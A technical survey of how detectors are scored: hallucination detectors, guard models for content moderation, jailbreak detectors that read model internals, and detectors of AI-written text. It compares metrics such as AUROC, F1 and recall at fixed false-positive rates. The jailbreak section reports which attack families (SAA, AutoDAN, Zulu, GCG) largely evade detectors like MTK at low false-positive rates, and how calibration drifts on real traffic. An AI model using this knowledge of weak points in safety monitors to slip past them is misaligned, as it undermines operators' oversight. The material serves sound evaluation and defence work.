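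"Entity-level" scoring also differs between papers. Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity by dividing 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 units averaging 1.6 words. Words such as "he" and "on" count as non-hallucinated, and 15% of all units are hallucinated. Obeso and colleagues score only annotated entities, mainly names, dates and citations, so their non-hallucinated examples are mostly facts that could have been wrong.

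HalluEntity's researchers averaged token scores within each unit and used Llama-3 8B to compute them:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (improbability of the token) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Flagging every unit would give an F1 of 0.26. Claim-conditioned probability does no better, and its recall of 1.0 shows that its best threshold flags everything. Focus combines improbability with uncertainty passed on from earlier words, and scores words outside a list of keyword types as zero. Part of its lead therefore comes from excluding function words, which are rarely false. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus often flags accurate names, so its lead might be smaller on a test restricted to names and dates.

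If errors were independent across the 120 units in each biography, nearly every biography would contain one, so whole-response labels would leave almost no negatives. Yeh and colleagues had to leave out semantic entropy because it gives one score per answer rather than scoring parts of the answer separately.

Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.76 for perplexity on entities in long answers by Llama 3.1 8B, well above the 0.57 for likelihood on HalluEntity. The two measures are closely related, but Obeso and colleagues use the model to score its own text, whereas HalluEntity uses one model to score text from another. They also use different negatives and different ways of converting token scores to entity scores.

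Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has an AUROC of 0.867 on entities in long answers, where it catches 65% of false entities at a 10% false-positive rate. The AUROC is 0.948 on TriviaQA, where the only entity scored is the answer, and 0.864 on mathematics problems, where the unit is the whole solution. They use the maximum token score in all three cases, but the questions and labels change along with the unit, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the unit.

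### Scoring the boundaries of a span

AUROC often can't be computed for spans. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) explains that there are no true negatives to count, because the set of possible unmarked spans isn't clearly defined. Span benchmarks therefore measure the overlap between predicted and marked text. Character F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted characters that are marked) and recall (the share of marked characters that are predicted). Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters that are both predicted and marked, divided by the number that are predicted, marked or both.

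*SHAM-Bench* (2026) argues that F1 and IoU should produce similar rankings, since IoU equals F1/(2 − F1) for a single response. The rankings can still differ when scores are averaged over responses. Suppose two detectors are each scored on two responses. The first is perfect on one response and misses the other entirely, so it averages 0.50 on both metrics. The second has an F1 of 0.60 on each response, so it averages 0.60 on F1 but only 0.43 on IoU. The second detector therefore ranks higher on F1 and lower on IoU.

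Annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. The shared task Mu-SHROOM keeps each annotator's spans instead of merging them. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes the task's two official scores, an IoU against the text that more than half of the annotators marked and a correlation with soft labels that include text marked by only one annotator.

Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference is marked by character, word, entity or sentence. Each unit has its own metric, so the range doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the unit and how much from the metric.

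Their experiment on the 154 English test examples of Mu-SHROOM separates the effects better. The examples have 1,665 sets of spans, about eleven each. Belikova and Rykov treat one annotator's spans as the prediction and combine the others' into a reference. The reference is either the text that a majority marked or the union of everything anyone marked. They compare six metrics:

- Exact-span F1 gives credit only if both ends of a span match.
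- Character F1 and character IoU measure overlap as above.
- DetEval-1D, adapted from the detection of text in images, normally requires a prediction to cover at least 80% of the reference span and at least 40% of the prediction to lie inside it. It gives partial credit for split or merged spans.
- CLEval-1D counts characters and subtracts a small penalty for splits and merges.
- Span Coverage F1, their own proposal, combines the share of predicted spans that lie wholly inside a reference span with the share of reference spans that contain at least one prediction.

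If the reference is "in 2002" and the prediction is "2002", exact-span F1 is 0, character F1 is 0.73, IoU is 0.57, DetEval-1D is 0 and Span Coverage F1 is 1. Swapping the reference and prediction leaves the first three scores unchanged, but DetEval-1D becomes 1 and Span Coverage F1 becomes 0.

| Metric | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per reference span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
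| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Each row uses one metric and each column uses one reference. The predictions in the first two columns are identical. Exact-span F1 drops under the union while Span Coverage F1 rises, because the union is broader than the majority, so an individual annotator's spans rarely match its boundaries but often fit inside it.

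Belikova and Rykov reasonably defend their metric by noting that in 22% of the pairs of differing, non-empty annotations, one person's spans lie within the other's, and neither choice is clearly wrong. But the last column shows that predicting a single character inside each reference span covers 3.1% of the marked text and earns a perfect score. Shortening a predicted span can never lower its Span Coverage F1, so developers could improve their scores by trimming every prediction. They would still have to find the right regions, but a user would see only a fragment of each error. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the metric alongside character F1 or IoU.

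The first column also gives a rough human baseline. Individual annotators score 0.288 on exact-span F1 against the majority of the other annotators, so a detector that scores 0.30 may be placing boundaries about as well as a person. A score of 0.30 would be poor on character F1, where people score 0.653.

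## Content-moderation models compared by F1 and by area measures

Guard models are language models that classify whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply breaks a content policy. In a 2026 comparison of 13 guards, Qwen3Guard ranked first on average AUPRC but fourth on average F1, although both metrics came from the same outputs. The rankings differed mainly because F1 depends on each guard's threshold for labeling a text unsafe, while AUPRC depends only on how the guard's scores rank the texts.

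### From the word "unsafe" to a score

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many later guards share. The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories, such as criminal planning, followed by the conversation. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated.

Before choosing a word, a language model assigns each candidate a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two verdict words, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and compute

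p(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ).

If u is 1 and s is 0, the score is 0.73. Picking the more likely of the two words is the same as flagging every text that scores above 0.5.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a slightly different formula. It takes the probability of the word the model produced and subtracts it from 1 if that word was "safe". The two formulas agree when the verdict words share all the probability. But if 10% goes to other words, a text with 0.48 on "unsafe" and 0.42 on "safe" scores 0.48, while a text with those two probabilities swapped scores 0.52. The guard flags the first text and passes the second, even though the second has the higher score. This should be rare in a well-trained guard, but anyone reproducing an AUPRC needs to know which formula the paper used.

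Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guards and reported F1, recall and FPR, because some commercial services, such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return only a verdict and no explicit score. They also argue that nobody has shown the word probabilities of open guards to be calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of texts scored 0.8 are unsafe. This second reason is weaker, because area measures use only the order of the scores and don't require calibration.

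### The same outputs in two rankings

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports both F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and AUPRC. The paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe. It flags the text if the first estimate is higher, rather than predicting a verdict word. The table compares it with two conventional guards on two sets of user prompts and on the average of six test sets.

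| AUPRC / F1 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Six-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.898 / 0.689 | 0.862 / 0.685 | 0.941 / 0.828 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.845 / 0.776 | 0.857 / 0.751 | 0.927 / 0.849 |
| NemoGuard | 0.820 / 0.768 | 0.852 / 0.775 | 0.906 / 0.832 |

On OpenAI Moderation, the F1 ranking is the reverse of the AUPRC ranking, though the AUPRC differences are too small to mean much. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard leads by 5 points on AUPRC but trails by 9 on F1.

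Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and called this its best-performing variant. Qwen's technical report (2025) lists the same strict F1 on ToxicChat, 0.689, but 0.828 in loose mode, which counts controversial content as safe. On OpenAI Moderation, loose mode raises F1 from 0.688 to 0.813. Both loose scores beat those of the other two guards in the table, so Qwen3Guard's low F1 on these two sets comes from the choice of mode.

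Loose mode is better on some benchmarks, but on the Aegis test set it lowers F1 from 0.914 to 0.760. Qwen's headline average for English prompts, 0.900, uses the better-scoring mode on each benchmark, which a user could not identify without labelled data. With one mode throughout, the average is 0.862 (strict) or 0.863 (loose). Both are below the 0.870 of PolyGuard, a competing guard, while the headline average is three points above it.

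Lek and colleagues link the gap between the two metrics to poor calibration, which they measure by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. On ToxicChat, it is 0.120 for Qwen3Guard, 0.049 for NemoGuard and 0.040 for LLaDA-Guard. But only some kinds of miscalibration affect F1. Liu and colleagues found that guards tend to be overconfident, and tested a standard correction that divides both logits by the same constant. With a constant of 2, the score of 0.73 above becomes 0.62. Every score moves towards 0.5 but none crosses it, so ECE changes while F1 and AUPRC stay the same. F1 falls when scores are shifted in one direction, so that too many safe texts score above 0.5 or too many unsafe ones score below it.

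ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, is an extreme case of scores that are too low. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, about half of them unsafe, it has an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 of 0.262. Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.67. The larger ShieldGemma 9B has a lower AUPRC (0.884) but a much higher F1 (0.627). Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their study because it checks one policy at a time. Because of this, its results may also depend on how a team words or combines the policies.

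### What F1 hides at low false-positive rates

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, add recall at fixed false-positive rates. They built a test set of prompts and replies about finance, medicine and law, in which technical vocabulary often disguises the harm. These are the results for prompts:

| Guard | F1 | Default FPR | Default recall | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
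| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.173 | 0.1% | 10.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.755 | 25.2% | 73.1% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 0.705 | 1.3% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 0.829 | 6.7% | 78.1% | 43.5% | 75.4% |
| WildGuard | 0.844 | 3.2% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 2.4% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |

Llama Guard 2 has a far higher F1 than ShieldGemma, whose default threshold is so high that it flags almost nothing. But Llama Guard 2 wrongly flags a quarter of the safe prompts, and when both models are set to a 5% false-positive rate, ShieldGemma catches more of the harmful ones.

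The two Aegis-Guard models differ by 12 points in F1 but hardly at all in recall at either fixed rate. Their developers trained both from the same model on the same data, which has a "needs caution" label for borderline content. The Defensive version treats that label as unsafe, and the Permissive version treats it as safe. The two models appear to rank prompts about equally well but have different cutoffs between safe and unsafe.

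Two guards with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in how many harmful prompts they catch at a low false-positive rate. WildGuard leads Aegis-Guard Defensive by only 1.5 points of F1, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches 67.0% of harmful prompts, while Aegis-Guard Defensive catches 43.5%.

WildGuard itself does badly on prompts from another test set, Aegis 2.0. Its F1 is 0.808, higher than Llama Guard 3's 0.764, but it wrongly flags 41.2% of safe prompts. The published error rates imply that about 54% of the prompts are unsafe, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.70. At a 1% false-positive rate, WildGuard catches 4.6% of unsafe prompts and Llama Guard 3 catches 44.1%.

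XSTest, another benchmark in the study, has only 250 safe prompts, so measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate allows only two false positives. The overall recall figures in the table are plain averages of the results for finance, medicine and law, each apparently with its own threshold. A company that applies one threshold to all three subjects may get lower recall.

### From error rates to F1, and what can't be recovered

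The earlier formula for F1 also works on published error rates. Liu and colleagues measured Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat in 2024 and found an FPR of 5.0% and a false-negative rate of 50.0%. The test set has 362 unsafe prompts and 2,491 safe ones, a prevalence of 12.7%. The guard therefore catches 181 unsafe prompts, misses 181 and wrongly flags about 125 safe ones:

F1 = 2 × 181 / (2 × 181 + 125 + 181) = 0.54.

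This matches the F1 that Lek, Choi and Qwen each report for the same guard and dataset (0.540, 0.537 and 0.538). If the dataset had equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.65.

That increase of 0.11 is as large as some published improvements. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on Taiwanese data and report that its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.538 to 0.645. They took the 0.538 from Qwen's report, so the comparison is valid only if both teams tested on the same mix of prompts.

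The same two error rates don't determine an AUROC, because they fix only one point on the ROC curve, at an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.50. The curve can take any path through that point that never falls. If the TPR is 0 before that point and 0.50 from there until the end, the area is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. If the TPR is 0.50 from the start and jumps to 1 just after the point, the area is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 = 0.975.

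An estimate therefore needs an assumption about the curve's shape. Under the normal model used earlier, the classes are 1.64 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.88. The model also predicts a recall of 24.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, close to the 24.9% that Choi and colleagues measured. It fits the left end of the curve well, but most of the area lies above a 5% false-positive rate, where these papers report no measurements.

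Inferring F1 from AUROC is no easier. Under the same model and at ToxicChat's prevalence, a guard with an AUROC of 0.88 can have an F1 anywhere from 0, if it flags nothing, to about 0.55 at the best threshold. Llama Guard 3's F1 at its default threshold is close to that maximum, so a better threshold would barely raise it on this dataset.

### Datasets that disagree about what is unsafe

Each benchmark's annotators follow their own content policy. The policies vary in strictness and in the topics they cover, and these differences affect the metrics in different ways.

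Suppose 100 prompts include 10 that are clearly harmful and 10 that are borderline, and a guard flags all 20. If a strict dataset labels all 20 as harmful, the guard's F1 is 1. If a lenient dataset labels only the 10 clear cases as harmful, precision falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The guard's AUROC is 1 on both datasets if it scores the clear cases above the borderline ones, and those above the rest. Raising the threshold would then bring its F1 on the lenient dataset back to 1. Qwen3Guard's two modes make a similar adjustment, and their results suggest that ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are more lenient than Aegis.

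Changing the threshold cannot make up for a difference between the topics a service was built to flag and those in the test dataset. OpenAI's moderation service has an F1 of 0.79 on OpenAI's own dataset but 0.005 on the finance, medicine and law prompts of Choi and colleagues, who present this as a severe limitation of such services. But OpenAI's dataset covers sexual content, hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, whereas the Choi dataset also counts fraud and unqualified professional advice. The near-zero F1 probably reflects what the service was built to flag at least as much as how well it handles technical language.

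Policies also vary by place. One prompt in Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese test set is a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion and labelled it safe, but Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged it. Political topics accounted for 18 of its 21 false positives.

Inan and colleagues note that two policies with identical categories can still differ in how strict they are within each category. They adapt Llama Guard by putting the test set's own categories in its input, which a service with fixed categories doesn't allow. For such services, they use the highest score in any category as the overall score. When they test one category at a time, they drop the positive examples from all other categories. They acknowledge that this may remove the hardest negatives and make the services look better than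 they are.

Two papers can use the same dataset name but have different positives. Qwen reports an F1 of 0.642 for WildGuard on SafeRLHF, as do Choi and colleagues, but Lek and colleagues report 0.924. Prevalence doesn't explain the gap, because about half the replies are unsafe in both versions. The threshold doesn't explain it either, because Choi and colleagues found that WildGuard catches only 32.8% of unsafe replies at a 5% false-positive rate, which is incompatible with the AUPRC of 0.978 that Lek and colleagues report. The two groups probably used different replies or labels.

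### Choosing between F1 and area measures

F1 has the advantage of measuring the guard's actual decisions. Lek and colleagues defend the 0.5 threshold, arguing that operators often don't know the prevalence they would need to tune a better one. If a company installs a guard with its default settings, its users experience the errors those settings produce, however high the AUPRC. For commercial services that return only a verdict, those decisions may be all that an evaluator can measure.

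Area measures are fairer than F1 to a guard whose threshold nobody has tuned. An operator can fix a badly placed threshold with a modest sample of labelled traffic, but can't fix a poor ranking by changing the threshold. AUPRC, the area measure Lek and Chu chose, has a chance level of 0.13 on ToxicChat and about 0.5 on SafeRLHF, so readers can use it to rank guards on one dataset but not to compare scores from different datasets.

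Choi and colleagues' combination of error rates at the default threshold and recall at fixed false-positive rates (FPRs) is more useful than either alone. The default FPR and false-negative rate describe the guard as shipped, and readers can use them to calculate F1 at any prevalence. Recall at 1% and 5% FPR indicates how much an operator could gain by moving the threshold, if the safe messages used to set it resemble those the guard will process.

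## Jailbreak detectors when a threshold meets real user traffic

A detector's recall at a 5% false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts are used to measure that rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this on jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals. They ran the released code for one detector, MTK, with its developers' configured random seeds, and reproduced its score for every prompt and its AUROC for every attack family. They then set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

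The study covers four open chat models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. It tests MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe, with windowed perplexity as a text-only baseline. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's hidden states resemble those that precede a refusal.

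The reproduced scores match the September 2026 release of MTK, not the table in the original paper, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For each model, the average AUROC in the paper is within 0.02 of the average in the release. Scores for individual families differ by up to 0.07. For example, the AUROC for IJP on Llama-3 is 0.909 in the paper and 0.982 in the release.

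### How MTK scores a prompt

MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it takes the activations at the prompt's last token and ranks all the references by distance. It then finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the ranking. If m_j is the number of malicious references nearer than the j-th nearest harmless one, this average is

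r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · sum of m_j, with k = 10.

If no malicious reference comes before them, the ten harmless ones hold places 1 to 10 and r is 5.5. If three malicious references are nearer than all ten, r is 8.5. A model with 32 layers gives 32 such numbers per prompt. The detector fits an isolation forest to the harmless references' lists of numbers. This algorithm gives high anomaly scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and the detector uses the anomaly score of a new prompt as its own score.

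### A 5% threshold on other people's prompts

To set a threshold for a target false-positive rate (FPR) of α, one scores a sample of harmless prompts and picks the score that a share α of them exceed, which is the (1 − α) quantile. With 200 prompts and an α of 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold. The realised FPR is the share of a separate set of harmless prompts that score above the same threshold.

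Tehabsim and colleagues took their 200 calibration prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's realised FPR with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. They then applied the Dolly thresholds to 500 harmless user prompts from ToxicChat:

| Realised FPR on ToxicChat | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
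| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the realised rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates are higher. Thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower rates, so the small sample isn't the cause. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. Some of the prompts treated as harmless could be unlabelled jailbreaks, but removing the ones with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little.

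Part of the explanation for MTK is that 300 of its 800 harmless references also come from Dolly, so it scores Dolly prompts as unusually normal. The linear probe learns from the same references. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference bank and still overshoots on all four models.

Zhang and colleagues tested a Dolly threshold on a different kind of harmless prompt, the kind that sounds dangerous but isn't. MTK flagged only 2% of these prompts, which came from OR-Bench. However, another 200 of the bank's harmless references also come from OR-Bench, so this test didn't use a new source either.

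### Thresholds that drift up and down

Other detectors have the same problem. *SALLIE* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 6% of harmless text prompts in testing, although its threshold was set to flag at most 0.1% in validation. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a calibration rule that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Zero flags in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance in the calibration sample can't explain either figure.

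The false-positive rate in real traffic can also be lower than the rate the threshold was set for. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. The probe flagged 5.4% of new difficult harmless sessions but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary code could therefore lower the threshold and catch more misuse.

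Conformal calibration offers a mathematical guarantee on the false-positive rate, but the guarantee weakens when user traffic differs from the calibration data. Each new item gets a p-value, which is one plus the number of harmless calibration items that score at least as high, divided by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration items. The detector flags items with a p-value of at most α. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConformalGuard* that this keeps the false-positive rate at or below α if the calibration items and later harmless items are exchangeable, as if they came in random order from one pool. If the two distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), the bound becomes α + ε. For MTK on Llama-2, the rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 24% implies that Dolly and ToxicChat differ by about 0.19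 or more, so the guarantee would still allow an increase of roughly that size.

Coarse scores can make a threshold miss its target even when the data stay the same, and conformal calibration helps with this. When Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate emails for phishing, it gave only 11 different scores. A threshold chosen for a 1% FPR flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

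### Detection after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. MTK then had an actual FPR between 3.2% and 5.4% on other ToxicChat prompts, but it caught fewer attacks. Its detection rate, averaged over the twelve families, fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. With the new thresholds, the rate was 60.8% on Mistral and 55.4% on Vicuna. The linear probe's detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna, and GradSafe's fell from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral. HiddenDetect's rate on Mistral rose from 3.7% to 9.4% because its Dolly threshold had been too strict.

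The effect on a published figure is clearest for nanoGCG, one of the attack families. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK catches 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues came close to this with a threshold set on Dolly, catching 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts (93%), but caught only 18 (43%) with a threshold set on ToxicChat. A paper could report either result as "TPR at 5% FPR", so it should also name the harmless dataset used to set the threshold.

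For an operator, the false-positive rate largely determines the workload. Suppose a service receives 50,000 messages a day, 500 of them jailbreak attempts spread evenly over the twelve families. The table uses MTK's average detection rates on Llama-2 and rounds its false-positive rates:

| FPR | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Dolly threshold) | 12,375 | 482 | 4% |
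| 5% (ToxicChat threshold) | 2,475 | 285 | 10% |
| 1% (ToxicChat threshold) | 495 | 62 | 11% |

An operator who planned for 2,475 false alarms would get 12,375. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of the false alarms but nearly as large a share of the correct detections, so a flag is hardly more likely to be right.

Even a 1% FPR may be too high for a system that blocks messages automatically. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In Zhang and colleagues' results, MTK's recall on GCG attacks falls from 93% at a 5% FPR to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

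### High AUROC, few detections

At a 1% FPR, no internal detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' study catches more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reach 0.962. The contrast is sharpest for a family called SAA. These are all the cases in which an internal detector has an AUROC above 0.9 on it:

| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
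| MTK, Mistral | 0.981 | 100% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, Mistral | 0.968 | 46.6% | 0% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.957 | 81.2% | 0% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe, Vicuna | 0.930 | 29.8% | 9.8% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0% |

Under the normal model used earlier, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR and 46% at 1%. MTK on Llama-2 falls far short of these rates because the SAA prompts score almost the same as one another. If 6% of harmless prompts rank above every attack in a family and the rest rank below, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold at 5% FPR catches no attacks and one at 7% catches them all. The real curve is nearly this steep, with detection of SAA rising from 11% to 100% as false alarms among the 500 ToxicChat prompts rise from 27 to 38.

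MTK's detection rates were almost the same on a new set with 850 different requests (11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3) as on the released SAA prompts, which all share one underlying request. The shared request is therefore probably not why the released prompts' scores are so close together. Other families also combine a high AUROC with a low detection rate at a 5% FPR. On Llama-2, MTK has an AUROC of 0.902 on Zulu but catches 3.4% of it, and on Mistral it has an AUROC of 0.925 on AutoDAN but catches 10.8%. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 have at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a TPR below 20%.

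These results are a strong reason to report TPR at a fixed FPR, but they also show that the metric can depend on very few prompts. Eleven harmless prompts make the difference between a detection rate of 11% and one of 100%, so a second team with a different sample of ToxicChat could easily get either. At a 1% FPR, the measured rate depends on about five prompts out of 500, and MTK's realised FPR ranged from 0.6% to 2.0%.

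AUROC can still help explain a low TPR. At a 5% FPR, HiddenDetect and MTK both catch almost no SAA prompts on Llama-3. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of 0.090 on these prompts, so no usable threshold would help. MTK has an AUROC of 0.918, so it could catch many of the attacks at a somewhat higher FPR.

### A new draw of the reference bank

MTK's scores also depend on which prompts are in the bank. If two malicious references are nearer to a prompt than any harmless one, r is 7.5 at that layer. A new bank without those two could give 5.5 for the same prompt. The isolation forest is trained on the bank too, so a new bank changes which prompts it scores as normal.

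Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of sources affects AUROC. With malicious references from SafeRLHF, the AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.929 when the harmless references came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat. Anyone rebuilding the bank from the paper's description would also get a different mix from the released one, because the paper describes 800 malicious prompts drawn evenly from three datasets, while the released bank has 600 from one and 100 from each of the others.

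Tehabsim and colleagues ran the release with 50 different seeds. Average AUROC varied relatively little, but detection of SAA on Mistral at a 5% FPR ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30% and a value of 100% at the configured seed. The seed affects the bank, the sample of attacks and the isolation forest, so they repeated the test and redrew only the bank. Detection again ranged from 0% to 100%. They caution that the differences between banks were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling prompts, so the bank isn't always the main source of variation.

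The configured seeds also perform unusually well, ranking first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on Llama-2. Seeds chosen without regard to AUROC would almost never rank this high, so some selection by AUROC seems likely, although Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about the reason. A user who draws a new bank should expect a slightly lower average AUROC and possibly very different results for a single family. The standard deviations in the original paper, which cover three runs and are at most 0.006, do not reflect this.

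To test cause and effect, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts had almost no effect. On Mistral, the SAA-like references lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a missed attack is therefore not a safe fix without retesting every other family.

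### Recommendations and limits

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend that papers name the harmless data used for calibration, measure the realised FPR on traffic like that in deployment, and report the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR. They prefer a 1% FPR, but would keep 5% for comparison with earlier work and AUROC as a secondary metric. For detectors with a reference bank, they also recommend testing several draws and checking the references for errors. These recommendations are sensible, but measuring a 1% FPR precisely takes more harmless prompts than the 500 they used. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 500 prompts and 0.1 with 10,000.

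The results don't refute MTK's main published AUROCs. Zhang and colleagues' main evaluation already included harmless ToxicChat prompts and set the threshold on part of a validation set. The released code lacks that step, so Tehabsim and colleagues couldn't reconstruct it exactly and used separate ToxicChat samples instead. However, the original paper's abstract claims 95% detection at a 5% FPR, and that claim is based on the Dolly threshold.

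The four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the effects may differ in size on current models. The study used adapted versions of GradSafe on three of the models and of HiddenDetect on all four, which makes it a poor basis for ranking detectors. ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for a particular company's traffic. The detection rates count attack prompts and don't measure how much harm was prevented. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

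## Detectors of AI-written text across generators and domains

Schools, publishers and conferences use detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text, with AI-written texts as the positives. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known detector, had an AUROC of 0.9887 in its original 2024 paper but 0.8405, 0.5533 and 0.4632 in later papers. Creo and Ranganath got 0.861 in their own test. They suggest several causes for the differences, including selective reporting, harder datasets and language models that write more like people.

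### How the detectors score a text

DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need no training examples of AI writing. Each runs the text through a scoring model, an open language model used in place of the unknown model that may have written the text.

DetectGPT relies on the observation that AI-written text tends to sit at a peak of the model's probability, so small changes make it less probable. Changes to human text have a weaker effect. The detector alters the text several times and computes

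score = log p(text) − average log p(altered versions).

*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit of 61 detectors for text, images and audio. By default, it makes ten altered versions of a text by masking 30% of the words and filling the gaps with a second model, T5.

Fast-DetectGPT scores a text without rewriting it. At each position, the scoring model gives a probability for every possible token, and the detector uses these to calculate the expected log-probability of a token drawn from the model. It subtracts this from the log-probability of the actual token, adds up the differences and divides by the standard deviation expected for such a sum. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected log-probability is −0.8. The most likely token is about 0.4 above that and the least likely is 1.5 below it. AI text tends to contain more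 tokens above the expected log-probability than human text does.

Binoculars uses two related models:

score = average surprise of the actual tokens / average cross-entropy between the two models.

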